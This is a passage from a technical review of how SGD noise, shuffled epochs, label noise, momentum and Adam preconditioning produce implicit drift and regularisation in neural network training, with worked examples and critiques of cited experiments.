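which is about ηc/(2B) in every direction where ηh is small. Reaching this level takes roughly 1/(2ηh) steps. At η = 0.1, that is 5 steps for h = 1 and 500,000 steps for h = 0.00001, so the flattest directions may never reach it during a run.

### Drift and diffusion in the predictions

The separation theorem of Litman and Guo limits the drift in a network's test predictions over a training time T to order T, and the diffusion from gradient fluctuations to order √(ηT/B). It rests on two main assumptions. The covariance of the fluctuations, projected onto the test predictions, must stay below a constant divided by B, and the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the predictions with respect to the parameters) must change at a bounded rate along the training path.

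They then consider a direction that carries only noise, meaning that the gradient along it would average to zero over fresh data. If the optimiser reuses a finite training set of N examples, the average gradient along this direction is typically of order 1/√N. This also assumes that replacing two training examples has little effect on the gradient. The predictions then move by about T/√N + √(ηT/B) along the noise direction, compared with T along a direction that carries real signal. Memorised noise therefore also drifts, but with 10,000 examples it does so about a hundred times more slowly than signal, up to constants.

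The theorem has a remainder term because predictions are not linear in the parameters. Litman and Guo bound this term by a constant times the sum of the squared step lengths. Training for time T takes T/η steps, each with squared length of order η², so the bound is of order ηT. This is negligible for short runs with small steps. After 1/η² steps, however, T equals 1/η, and both the remainder and the diffusion can be of order one.

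The drift in the theorem comes from average gradients at the points the optimiser reached, and those points depend partly on earlier noise. The theorem therefore does not rule out zero-mean noise producing a steady drift.

### Why SGD is not Brownian motion

A popular model uses a Langevin equation to describe SGD as Brownian motion in a fixed landscape, where the parameters move down L while random forces perturb them. Its continuous-time limit requires random displacements of order √η per step, but the random part of an SGD step is of order η. Ignashin and colleagues therefore derive the evolution of the parameter distribution directly from the discrete update. At order η², their equation contains a term proportional to the squared mean gradient. The standard Langevin model omits this term, although it keeps the diffusion term of the same order.

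They also point out that a new batch changes the shape of the loss as well as adding a force. Suppose that a one-dimensional loss has average curvature h and that the curvature varies between batches with variance Γ. Each step multiplies the variance of the parameter by (1 − ηh)² + η²Γ, apart from the fresh noise that it adds. The variance stays finite only if

h + Γ/h < 2/η.

The Langevin model gives the weaker condition Γ/h < 2/η. With η = 0.1, h = 10 and Γ = 150, 2/η is 20. The left side of the first condition is 25, so that condition fails, while the left side of the Langevin condition is 15, so it holds. The Langevin model therefore predicts a stable spread, but under SGD the variance grows by at least 50% per step.

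Differences in curvature between batches lower the edge-of-stability threshold below its full-batch value of 2/η. Ignashin and colleagues assume that training draws batches independently, so their equation doesn't apply exactly to shuffled epochs, where consecutive batches are correlated.

### How fluctuations produce a push

At the edge of stability, the squared size of the oscillation pushed gradient descent toward lower sharpness. Random fluctuations also have a positive mean square, so they act in the same way. If the parameters fluctuate around an average θ̄ with covariance C, their average gradient is

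∇L(θ̄) + ½∇tr(CH) + higher-order terms,

where the derivative of tr(CH) acts on H only. The term linear in the fluctuation has averaged out, and what remains is a push toward parameters where the loss is less curved in the directions that fluctuate.

Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, express this as two equations. The mean of the parameters descends L + ½tr(CH), while C evolves according to the curvature and the batch noise. The equations reduce to the central flow when there is no batch noise. If the curvature varies between batches, the instability threshold falls below 2/η, as in the one-dimensional example.

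Schmid and Murray compared the equations with many SGD runs of the same network. In a deep linear network, the equations predicted the learning curves far more accurately than gradient flow did at large learning rates and small batch sizes. In a nonlinear network that classified two MNIST digits, including C improved the predicted mean path, and the improvement grew with the batch noise. The predictions failed when the distribution of parameters across runs became strongly non-Gaussian, as expected, since the equations track only its mean and covariance.

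### Shuffled epochs

When SGD shuffles the data and uses every example once per epoch, the sampling errors would cancel over the epoch if the parameters stayed fixed. They don't cancel because each batch's update changes the parameters at which the next gradient is computed.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated what is left on average. Let an epoch contain K = N/B batches with gradients gₖ and Hessians Hₖ. To second order in η, an epoch moves the parameters by

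−ηKG + η² × (sum of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j).

Averaged over all orders, every pair of different batches contributes half the time. The sum contains no terms in which a batch interacts with itself, whereas gradient flow over the same total time includes them. Matching the result to a continuous flow, as in the analysis of gradient descent, gives the modified loss

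L + (η/4)‖G‖² + (η/4K) × (sum of ‖gₖ − G‖² over the batches).

The first correction is the one Barrett and Dherin found for full-batch training. The second penalises differences between the batches' gradients and is about (η/4B) tr(Σ) on average when B is much smaller than N. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size therefore doubles this penalty, which favours parameters at which the examples have similar gradients.

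An example with two parameters, x and z, and two batches with losses xz and −xz isolates this effect. The mean training loss is zero everywhere, so G is also zero and full-batch gradient descent never moves the parameters. In a shuffled epoch, a step on the first batch moves (x, z) to (x − ηz, z − ηx), and a step on the second moves this to ((1 − η²)x, (1 − η²)z). The opposite order gives the same endpoint. At η = 0.1, both parameters shrink by 1% per epoch and halve in about 69 epochs.

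If the optimiser instead draws one of the two batches independently at each step, the average position across runs never changes. The runs diffuse away from the origin rather than drifting toward it as they do under shuffling. Their expected squared distance from the origin grows by 1% per step and roughly quadruples over the same 138 steps.

The modified loss can have different minima from L. At a minimum of L where the gradients of individual examples still differ, G is zero but the variance penalty usually has a nonzero gradient, so the average path moves away. The full-batch correction doesn't have this effect because it is zero wherever G is zero. If the network fits every example exactly, all the batch gradients are zero and the two losses have the same global minima.

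The result describes the average over shuffles rather than any single run, and it holds only if ηK times the curvature is small over a whole epoch. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is extreme, since K is usually large. For example, with η = 0.1, K = 200 and a curvature of 1, the product is 20.

Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, relaxes the condition on curvature but still assumes that the parameters move only a little during the stretch of training he analyses. He finds that in sharply curved directions shuffled SGD behaves on average like SGD with independent draws, while in flat directions it lowers the trace of the gradient covariance, most strongly where the training loss opposes this least. If a connected set of stationary points includes some with lower gradient variance, shuffled SGD drifts toward them.

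In one of Beneventano's experiments, a ReLU network started at a poor local minimum. SGD escaped to a global minimum under both sampling schemes, but shuffled SGD did so faster and with smaller oscillations. His theory also predicts that shuffled SGD departs early from the full-batch path, because the average correction from shuffling can be larger than the gradient-descent steps once the sharpness exceeds 1/η by a margin that grows with B/η. This would help explain why SGD often leaves that path before its sharpness reaches 2/η.

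Smith and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty by adding it explicitly to the loss. This raised the test accuracy of networks trained with small learning rates, closing the gap to those trained with larger ones. Like Barrett and Dherin's similar test, these experiments don't show how closely the formula describes SGD's path at large learning rates.

### Drift along the minimiser manifold

Noise can also produce a drift when every draw is independent. The clearest results are for label noise, where the experimenter adds a new random error to an example's label each time the optimiser uses that example. If these errors have variance τ² and the loss is squared error, the gradient noise at a point that fits every original label has covariance exactly τ²H/B. H is zero along the minimiser manifold, so the noise has no component in those directions and cannot directly push the parameters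 along the manifold.

Instead, the noise shakes the parameters across the manifold. After about 1/(ηh) steps, the variance in each curved direction settles near ητ²/(2B). Putting this into ½∇tr(CH) gives a push along the manifold of

−(ητ²/4B) ∇tr(H)

per unit of training time. A step lasts for a time η, so the parameters move by an amount of order η² per step. Nothing pulls them back along the manifold, and after about 1/η² steps they have moved a distance that doesn't vanish as η goes to zero. Since Σ = τ²H here, the penalty behind this push equals (η/4B) tr(Σ), the same formula as for shuffled epochs, although it has a different cause.

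Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) first proved a local version in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They showed that a point with zero training error attracts SGD with label noise only if it is a local minimum, along the manifold, of the average squared length of ∇fᵢ. At zero training error, this average equals tr(H), up to the scaling of the loss. Their analysis covers about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the parameters move only about η^0.4.

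Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extend the result to the full 1/η² steps and to any noise covariance. They assume that the draws are independent, the minimisers form a smooth manifold, the Hessian has constant rank on it, and gradient flow from nearby points returns to it. As η goes to zero, the distribution of the parameters after T/η² steps then approaches that of a random process on the manifold. In general this process diffuses and drifts, but under label noise only the drift toward a lower Hessian trace remains.

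Other kinds of noise can favour different minimisers. Li and colleagues find that under isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, the parameters diffuse along the manifold while drifting toward a smaller product of the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues. Suppose one minimiser has non-zero eigenvalues 100 and 1, and another has 20 and 20. The trace falls from 101 to 40 between the first and the second, but the product rises from 100 to 400. If both quantities change steadily along a path between them, label noise pushes the parameters toward the second minimiser, because it reduces the trace, and isotropic noise pushes them toward the first. The claim that "noise favours flat minima" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how flatness is measured.

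Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, also cover learning rates that are not very small. In their modified loss, each curvature h contributes

−ln(1 − ηh/2)/(2η)

to the penalty, multiplied by ητ²/B. This is about h/4 when ηh is small, which gives the trace again. At ηh = 1.9, it is more than three times h/4. The penalty therefore falls increasingly on the sharpest directions as they approach the stability limit.

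Damian and colleagues also show that some noise has no corresponding penalty. For a general noise covariance, the noise lowers a statistic of the Hessian that depends on the current parameters and can keep changing as they move. They construct an example in which ordinary minibatch SGD cycles forever, so its motion is systematic but does not steadily reduce any quantity.

For an unmonitored objective M, label noise along the manifold contributes about

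−(η²τ²/4B) ∇M·∇tr(H)

per step, with both gradients restricted to the manifold. M falls if it tends to increase with the trace and rises if it tends to decrease with it. The fluctuations across the manifold also shift the average of M by ½tr(∇²M C), but this shift stops growing once the fluctuations have settled.

### A two-parameter example

The loss ½(uv − 1)² shows the drift without approximation. It is the earlier two-parameter model with a and b renamed u and v, so gradient flow conserves u² − v² and the sharpness at a minimiser is u² + v².

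Now add label noise. If r is the noisy residual at the current step, the update is

u → u − ηrv and v → v − ηru.

Squaring the updated u and v and subtracting shows that each step multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²r². The terms linear in r cancel, so this factor is the same whether the noise raised or lowered the label. Although the residual r averages near zero, r² does not, and the imbalance u² − v² shrinks at every step where r is non-zero.

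If the noise adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability, r² averages at least 0.25. At η = 0.1 and r² = 0.25, the imbalance halves in about 280 steps.

| Steps | u² − v² | Sharpness where uv = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.47 |
| 280 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 550 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 830 | 0.5 | 2.06 |

Noise-free gradient descent has the same multiplier, but its residual soon reaches zero, which is why the imbalance hardly changed in the earlier run at η = 0.1. Label noise keeps the residual from settling at zero, so the imbalance continues to shrink toward zero and the sharpness toward its minimum of 2. At η = 0.01, the same halving takes about 28,000 steps, in line with the 1/η² rule. If the optimiser averages 256 independent label errors per step, the halving takes 256 times as long, or about 71,000 steps at η = 0.1.

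This model's predictions depend only on uv, which fluctuates around 1 throughout, so the drift does not systematically change them. It does in other models, such as one that Li and colleagues analyse. Their model is a linear predictor with more weights than training examples, where each weight is u² − v² with its own u and v. If only κ of the d true weights are non-zero, SGD with label noise recovers them from on the order of κ ln d examples. Full-batch gradient descent from a large initialisation fits the training set just as well, but needs on the order of d examples to predict accurately on new data.

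### Entropic forces

Gradient flow conserves u² − v² because multiplying u and dividing v by the same factor leaves every example's loss unchanged. Neural networks have many such symmetries, including the rescaling of ReLU units, and gradient flow conserves a quantity for each continuous one.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, give a general account of how SGD breaks these symmetries. They add (η/4) times the average squared length of the batch gradient to the loss, the same correction that Smith and colleagues derived for shuffled epochs. By analogy with thermodynamics, they call this term an effective entropy and the push it produces an entropic force. In the example, the gradient's squared length is r²(u² + v²). Rescaling u against v changes this length but not the loss, so the entropic force pushes toward u² = v².

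Ziyin and colleagues prove that a continuous symmetry can generally survive the added term only if it preserves the length of the parameter vector, as a rotation does. Discrete symmetries that preserve this length, such as swapping two hidden units, always survive under a single scalar learning rate. For a ReLU network, they replace the conserved quantities with conditions that hold at a local minimum of the modified loss. Without weight decay, the average squared gradient is the same for every layer. With weight decay, the minimum is a compromise between equal gradients and equal weight norms. Conclusions that depend on exact conservation laws therefore hold only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

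Averaging the correction over batches is reasonable for shuffled epochs but less accurate for independent draws. In the example with losses xz and −xz, the averaged correction predicts that the parameters shrink toward the origin, which happens under shuffling but not under independent draws. The conclusion about the symmetry still holds in both cases, because each step multiplies x² − z² by exactly 1 − η² whichever batch the optimiser draws, even while independent runs spread outward.

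In their main experiment on balance, Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST images with labels generated by another network, and the gradients of different layers and neurons became balanced as predicted. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate at epoch 100, after which the gradients grew. This fits the theory, because a lower learning rate weakens the penalty on them. They argue that only the entropic term can explain the growth, but that seems too strong, because a lower learning rate also raises the stability limit 2/η, so the parameters can enter sharper regions where the gradients may be larger.

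### Experiments with label noise

Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in one dimension. Without label noise, five random initialisations produced five different curves, all passing through every point. With label noise, ten initialisations produced similar, simpler curves. In another comparison, the learned curve had a length of about 5.2 without noise and 4.3 with it. The noisy network first reached a training error close to zero, and its curve then straightened over a much longer period, as expected if the drift is slower than ordinary descent by a factor of η.

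They also tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. SGD quickly fitted the training data both with and without label noise. The test error levelled off at a high value without label noise, but with it the error fell to zero over a number of steps that scaled as 1/η².

Damian and colleagues ran a harder test on ResNet-18, a full-size image network. They started from two solutions that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but generalised poorly. The first came from full-batch training and had a test accuracy of 76%. The second had a test accuracy of 48% because the network had been made to memorise random labels before learning the true ones. They then trained from each solution with a batch size of 256, randomly changing 20% of the labels each time they were used.

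The network matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start when it began at the full-batch solution, and came within one percentage point when it began at the adversarial solution. The trace of the Hessian fell during training and correlated strongly with test accuracy, and higher learning rates strengthened the effect. The experiment used three random seeds, no data augmentation and no weight decay. It is strong evidence that label noise can move a network a long way after it has fitted its training set, but it doesn't prove that the lower trace caused the better accuracy, since some other change in the network could have caused both.

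### Can an explicit penalty replace the noise?

If minibatch noise affects generalisation mainly through a penalty on gradients, full-batch training with a suitable penalty should do equally well. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021). With explicit regularisation, including a penalty on gradient size, full-batch training on CIFAR-10 reached test accuracy comparable to a well-tuned SGD baseline. They concluded that full-batch training may be difficult partly because researchers have spent years tuning optimisers for small batches.

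This is a serious objection to the claim that networks need randomness to generalise. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that noise produces a systematic drift, because the penalty closely resembles the terms that backward error analysis attributes to SGD. Adding an explicit term to the loss can imitate a drift, but it would be hard to imitate pure diffusion this way.

Novack, Kaur and colleagues later compared several penalties in large-batch training (*Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, 2022). Penalising the gradient norm, averaged over small subsets of each batch, recovered the accuracy of small-batch SGD, but penalising the Jacobian of the network's outputs did not. Since the label-noise results predict a Jacobian penalty, this suggests that ordinary minibatch noise improves accuracy in some other way. Novack and colleagues also warned that positive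 findings on CIFAR-10 often reversed on other datasets, such as CIFAR-100, which weakens any general conclusion from either study.

Two networks with equal test accuracy can also differ in other ways, such as how their errors are distributed between subgroups. The accuracy comparisons therefore don't show whether the explicit penalty and the noise have the same effect on an unmonitored M.

### Ordinary sampling noise and single-pass training

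Unlike label noise, ordinary sampling noise may vanish at the minimisers. If a network fits every example exactly under squared-error loss, all the residuals and batch gradients are zero, so SGD stops wherever it first reaches zero loss. Damian and colleagues note that ordinary minibatch SGD would therefore stay at the poor solutions that SGD with label noise escaped. With cross-entropy loss, the batch gradients only approach zero, so the parameters can still move, but with very little noise to push them.

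Before that point, ordinary noise can still cause a drift, which slows as the loss falls. In the two-parameter example, the imbalance shrinks by a fraction η²r² per step, whatever the source of r. If the average of r² falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, the halving time rises from 280 steps to 28,000. The total drift therefore depends on how long the residuals stay large.

The results apply best to data that no model can fit perfectly. Blanc and colleagues point out that training with δ added to or subtracted from each label is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, once with each altered label. No network can give both answers for the same input, so the sampling noise never disappears. They suggest but do not prove that a large and difficult dataset might have a similar effect without artificial noise.

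Language data partly resemble such a dataset, because the same context can precede many different words. Under cross-entropy loss, if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, the gradient covariance equals the Fisher information matrix, which is also the main component of the Hessian. The noise would then be roughly proportional to the curvature, as in the label-noise theory. But real models match the true frequencies only approximately, and most are trained with Adam, which changes both the noise and the resulting drift.

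In single-pass training, the noise persists for another reason. The optimiser sees each example only once, so the model can't memorise an example and then revisit it. If the examples are independent, each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on new data. In the terms of Litman and Guo's theorem, a direction that carries only noise then has no first-order drift. The √(ηT/B) diffusion remains, as does any movement caused by curvature.

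The shuffle-averaged penalty is of little use in this setting because the whole run is one epoch, so ηK equals the entire training time and cannot be small. The manifold results apply only after the parameters have reached a minimum, and a single pass may end before that happens. Schmid and Murray's equations avoid both problems because they describe the mean and covariance of the parameters at any stage of training. However, their tests used small networks, and the equations become unreliable when the parameter distribution is far from Gaussian.

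## Momentum

In SGD with momentum, each step is −η times a buffer that adds up past gradients:

mₜ = gₜ + β gₜ₋₁ + β² gₜ₋₂ + …

Each gradient in the sum was computed at the parameters of its own step, so the buffer lags behind the current gradient. The weights sum to 1/(1 − β), and the weighted average age of the gradients is β/(1 − β) steps. At the common setting β = 0.9, the sum is 10 and the average age is 9 steps. When gradients change slowly, momentum at this setting therefore takes steps about ten times as long as plain SGD with the same η. To compare the two fairly, researchers usually match the effective learning rate, α = η/(1 − β).

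### Gradient lag

Suppose first that there is no minibatch noise. To first order, the gradient k steps ago was

G(θₜ₋ₖ) ≈ G(θₜ) + H(θₜ₋ₖ − θₜ).

An old gradient thus differs from the current one by the Hessian times a recent displacement. This displacement is largely predictable, because the parameters have been moving by about −αG per step, so k steps ago they were near θₜ + kαG. Adding up the old gradients with their weights gives a step of

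−α [G + (β/(1 − β)) αHG].

At β = 0.9, the second term is 9αHG, the change in the gradient over nine steps. Unless G is an eigenvector of the Hessian, this term is not parallel to G, so full-batch momentum has an off-gradient component, unlike full-batch gradient descent. The lag lengthens the step most in sharp directions, where the gradient has been shrinking fastest. With α = 0.001, it adds about 0.9% to the step along a direction with curvature 1 and about 9% along a direction with curvature 10.

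With minibatches, the recent displacement also contains sampling errors, so the current gradient predicts only part of the lag.

### Memory removal

Cattaneo and Shigida generalise this calculation to any optimiser whose update −ηFₜ(θₜ, …, θ₀) depends on its past. They first replace every past parameter setting in Fₜ with the current one. To correct for this, they multiply the derivative of Fₜ with respect to each past setting by the displacement since then, which they estimate using the same replacement. The resulting memoryless optimiser computes each step from the current parameters alone, given the sequence of batches.

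They prove that the replacement misses the original update by order η³ per step and stays within order η² of the original path for about 1/η steps. The proof requires a smooth update whose dependence on the past fades quickly enough. For full-batch momentum, the memoryless optimiser is gradient descent with learning rate α on

L + (αβ / (2(1 − β))) ‖G‖².

The added term penalises large gradients, with a coefficient of 4.5α at β = 0.9. (The method also covers Adam, where the memory of squared gradients adds a correction of the opposite sign.)

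The approximation fails in sharply curved directions, even while training is stable. On a quadratic with curvature h, the optimiser oscillates around the minimum once αh exceeds (1 − √β)²/(1 − β), or about 0.026 at β = 0.9. It can then pass the same point in both directions, which a rule that depends only on position cannot reproduce. At the same β, training remains stable until αh reaches 38, so the approximation fails for stable runs with αh anywhere between about 0.026 and 38.

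### The modified loss

Minibatches add a second penalty. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026), the same two researchers average the correction over all orders of the data in a shuffled epoch. For momentum and a large number of batches, they obtain

L + (αβ / (2(1 − β))) ‖G‖² + (αβ / (2(1 + β))) tr(Σ)/B.

This is the loss for an optimiser that still takes discrete steps. To find the corresponding continuous flow, one also has to add the finite-step correction, (α/4)‖G‖² in the full-batch case. The two penalties on ‖G‖² then add up to

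(α/4) · (1 + β)/(1 − β) · ‖G‖².

In *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent*, Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues (2023) derived this total directly by constructing a continuous path that stays within order η² of the momentum updates. At β = 0.9, the penalty is 19 times as strong as under gradient descent with the same effective learning rate.

The noise penalty does not grow in this way, because momentum smooths the noise in each step, which shrinks the finite-step part of the penalty by exactly as much as the lag adds.

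| Source | Multiple of (α/4)‖G‖² | Multiple of (α/4) tr(Σ)/B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient lag | 2β/(1 − β) = 18 | 2β/(1 + β) ≈ 0.95 |
| Finite step size | 1 | (1 − β)/(1 + β) ≈ 0.05 |
| Total at β = 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

Ghosh and colleagues' minibatch formula gives the same totals once the effective learning rates match. But they describe the whole penalty as about 1/(1 − β) times stronger under momentum, which can be true only when ‖G‖² makes up a large share of it. If tr(Σ)/B is 100 times ‖G‖², the combined penalty is only 18% larger than under plain SGD. So the amplification matters mainly for large batches, and it fades near a minimum because G goes to zero there.

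At a fixed α, momentum also raises the full-batch stability threshold by the same factor of 19. Far below the threshold, the stronger gradient penalty favours flatter paths, but once sharpness reaches the threshold for plain gradient descent, momentum allows it to keep rising. The 19-fold increase in the penalty therefore does not guarantee a flatter final network.

### Tests of the stronger penalty

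Ghosh and colleagues repeated Barrett and Dherin's two-parameter experiment with β set to 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and α fixed at 0.01. All four runs reached zero loss, and the final weights had a smaller norm the higher β was. This matches the predicted direction of the bias, though every minimiser in that model computes the same function.

They also trained four image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, without weight decay, dropout or learning-rate schedules. Test accuracy was almost always highest at the largest momentum they tried, 0.8. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, it rose from 65.3% without momentum to 75.4%. But accuracy without momentum had a standard deviation of 18.1 percentage points over three seeds and the last five epochs, which suggests plain SGD was close to unstable. Momentum would correct that instability even if the gradient penalty had no effect, so the experiment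 does not isolate the penalty.

Their full-batch comparison used a ResNet-18 and 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The best accuracy was 96.22% with momentum and 95.72% without it. This gain of half a percentage point is small for a penalty that is supposed to be many times stronger, and the effective learning rates also differed between the runs.

Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, tried to remove the noise penalty by replacing the separate updates for each batch with a single update that combined the gradients of all the batches. On a large graph of products, test accuracy was higher with separate updates, by 6.8 percentage points under plain SGD and 5.8 under momentum. The similar gains are consistent with momentum leaving the noise penalty unchanged, but separate updates also mean more optimiser steps per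 epoch, which could explain much of the improvement in both cases.

### Random noise and persistent signals

Under momentum, a sampling error ξ moves the parameters by −ηξ in the step where it occurs, then by −ηβξ, −ηβ²ξ and so on. These add up to −αξ, where α = η/(1−β). Plain SGD with learning rate α makes the same displacement in one step, so momentum cancels none of the error.

*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) compares momentum with plain SGD for a constant mean gradient with independent noise. Momentum divides the variance of a single update by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 at β = 0.9. But the variance of the final position grows at the same rate per step as under plain SGD, because consecutive updates share much of their noise. At β = 0.9, the total reduction never exceeds the variance that plain SGD accumulates in about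 9.5 steps, which is less than 1% of the total after 1,000 steps.

A weak signal present in every gradient behaves differently because its contributions all have the same sign. If each gradient contains a constant bias b, the buffer builds up to b/(1 − β), and the parameters drift by −αb per step. The noise-to-bias ratio in a single update is √19, or about 4.4, times smaller than under plain SGD at the same α, so a small bias is easier to see in one update. This advantage disappears over a long run because drift and accumulated noise both grow as they do without momentum.

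A smooth training curve is therefore poor evidence that the result is less random. Wang and colleagues construct a limiting case in which the paths of plain SGD and SGD with momentum converge to the same straight line, but the length of the plain SGD path grows to infinity while that of the momentum path approaches the length of the line.

Momentum complicates the test for systematic motion as well, because the state of the optimiser now includes the buffer. If an experimenter repeats a step with fresh batches but keeps the same buffer, the old sampling errors inside it produce the same displacement every time and look like a bias. To separate the two, the experimenter also has to average over buffers built from different batches. (The carried-over errors also affect how sensitive training is to the order of the data.)

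### Motion under zero gradient

The buffer keeps moving the parameters after the gradient has vanished. If all later gradients are zero, a buffer m shrinks to βm, β²m and so on, and the remaining steps add up to

−η(β + β² + …)m = −(β/(1 − β)) ηm.

At β = 0.9, momentum m carries the parameters a further 9ηm in the direction of earlier travel, just over half of it in the first seven steps. If the gradient had been steady at G beforehand, m was about 10G, and the parameters coast the equivalent of nine more full steps.

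An unmonitored objective M then changes by about −9η∇M·m, even though the current data provide no gradient. This change is bounded, so a single stretch of zero gradients cannot produce sustained drift. The effect is also mostly a delay, because plain SGD at the matched learning rate would have made the whole displacement when the gradients arrived.

*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) analyses coasting under AdamW in a reinforcement-learning system. The system trains one language model to write both formal specifications and programs that meet them, and an automatic verifier marks each program as a success or a failure. Training compares attempts in groups of eight. If all eight fail, every attempt scores the same as the group's average, so the group contributes no gradient. If one attempt in 256 succeeds on average, all eight fail in about 97% of groups.

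While gradients are zero, AdamW at the usual settings multiplies its average gradient by 0.9 at each step, and the denominator shrinks much more slowly. Ignoring weight decay, each step is therefore about 0.9005 times as long as the one before. Yang calculates that these steps add up to about 9.05 times the last step before the gradients became zero, and gives "about ten steps" as a rule of thumb.

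Yang argues that coasting could damage the model because the last informative gradient may point in a poor direction. In a group with one success and seven failures, the update pushes the model away from those seven failures. In Yang's example with 256 equally likely outputs, each sampled failure receives 32 times the weight it would have if training included all 256. Momentum then continues this push over the following steps.

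Yang derives the coasting distance directly from AdamW's equations rather than measuring it, and calls the resulting interference with training a plausible mechanism. The runs Yang cites as consistent with this mechanism include two in which the model almost stopped producing valid specifications, starting at steps 300 and 420, while a third run remained stable until at least step 530. These runs differed in how training selected and combined its starting problems, so they do not show how much momentum contributed to the failures.

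The 97% figure also applies to groups, and an optimiser step usually combines several of them. With 64 independent groups per step, the whole gradient would be zero only about 13% of the time. Long runs of steps driven only by momentum would then be rare, although momentum would still mix old gradients into every step.

### Small learning rates

If momentum mainly delays the effect of each gradient, it should make little difference when the parameters move only slightly during the delay. Wang and colleagues prove this for SGD by comparing runs with and without momentum at the same α. Over about 1/α steps, the expected value of any sufficiently smooth function of the parameters differs between the two by at most a constant times √(α/(1 − β)). The result still holds when the noise grows as α shrinks, as happens when practitioners reduce the batch size in proportion to the learning rate.

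An unmonitored objective M can be one of these smooth functions, so the theorem also limits how far momentum can change M on average. But the constant depends on M and on the training time, so the theorem does not give a numerical limit for any particular network.

A second theorem covers the slow motion along a minimiser manifold, over about 1/α² steps. As α goes to zero, SGD with and without momentum approach the same random process, with the same diffusion and drift. In the two-parameter model with label noise, for example, the imbalance halved in about 280 steps at η = 0.1, and it should halve at about the same rate with β = 0.9 and η = 0.01. This agrees with the table above, where momentum leaves the total noise penalty unchanged and multiplies only a penalty that is zero on the manifold.

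The theorems are also compatible with the 19-fold penalty on ‖G‖². The penalty is still proportional to α, so its effect over a fixed training time disappears as α goes to zero. At a practical learning rate, the effect may be large enough to matter.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on five text-classification tasks with 512 examples per class. Average accuracies with and without momentum differed by at most 0.7 percentage points, and on two tasks they were identical to one decimal place. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large image dataset, SGD without momentum matched SGD with momentum at a batch size of 1,024, but momentum was clearly better at larger batch sizes, where the best learning rate was higher.

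The advantage at high learning rates probably comes from curvature. For noise proportional to the Hessian, the earlier formula gives a settled variance of αc/(B(2 − αh)) under plain SGD. Momentum replaces αh in the denominator with αh(1 − β)/(1 + β). This lowers the variance by only 5% at αh = 0.1, but by a factor of 19 at αh = 1.9, where plain SGD is close to unstable.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, at a batch size of 512 and an effective learning rate of 0.2. With these settings, momentum gave better test accuracy. They then replaced each step with ℓ smaller ones, dividing the learning rate by ℓ and combining pairs of batch gradients so that the variance of the noise rose by a factor of ℓ. This keeps the total effect of the noise about the same and divides the effect of curvature by ℓ. As ℓ increased, the advantage of momentum shrank until it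 was no longer evident. This is good evidence that momentum helped in this network by controlling the effects of curvature and not by reducing noise.

For plain SGD with a small learning rate, these results suggest that adding momentum at a matched α is unlikely to change M much. The effect could be larger in large-batch training, where both the lag and the shift in the stability threshold matter. The results do not apply directly to Yang's setting, because AdamW rescales every step. Even under plain SGD, coasting can change the outcome if training stops or switches to new data within about ten steps after a large gradient. If training stops, the parameters have covered only part of the displacement, and if the data changes, they cover the rest during the next task.

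## Adam-style preconditioning

Momentum averages gradients over past steps but treats every parameter alike. Adam also divides each coordinate by the recent typical size of its gradient, √(v̂ + ε). This gives coordinates with small gradients relatively longer steps, so the update points in a different direction from the mean gradient even without minibatch noise. With noise, each minibatch gradient affects both the numerator and the denominator, so the average of their ratio differs from the ratio of their averages. This noise effect can change where training settles, while the change in direction alone does not move the stationary points of the training loss.

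### Rotation without noise

In the earlier example with G = (1, 0.1), Adam's first step pointed about 39 degrees away from −G. If the mean gradient stays at G = (1, 0.01) and ε is negligible, every step is −η(1, 1), about 44 degrees away from −G. To first order, each step still lowers the loss by η‖G‖₁, where ‖G‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of G.

In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle is ‖G‖₁/(√n ‖G‖). It equals 1 if all coordinates have the same size and approaches 1/√n as one coordinate becomes much larger than the others. For a gradient with many Gaussian coordinates, the angle is about 37 degrees.

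Such a rotation can reverse the sign of the update's first-order effect on an unmonitored objective M. In the example, if ∇M = (1, −10), a gradient step lowers M by 0.9η, while the Adam step raises it by 9η.

Minibatch noise can reduce the rotation because it makes v̂ settle near Gᵢ² + Σᵢᵢ/B rather than Gᵢ². If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates of the example, the two denominators are about 1.41 and 1, and the rescaled mean gradient lies within half a degree of G. If the standard deviations are 1 and 0.01, the rotation is 44 degrees again. The rotation depends on how the typical gradient size varies between coordinates, whether that size comes from signal or noise.

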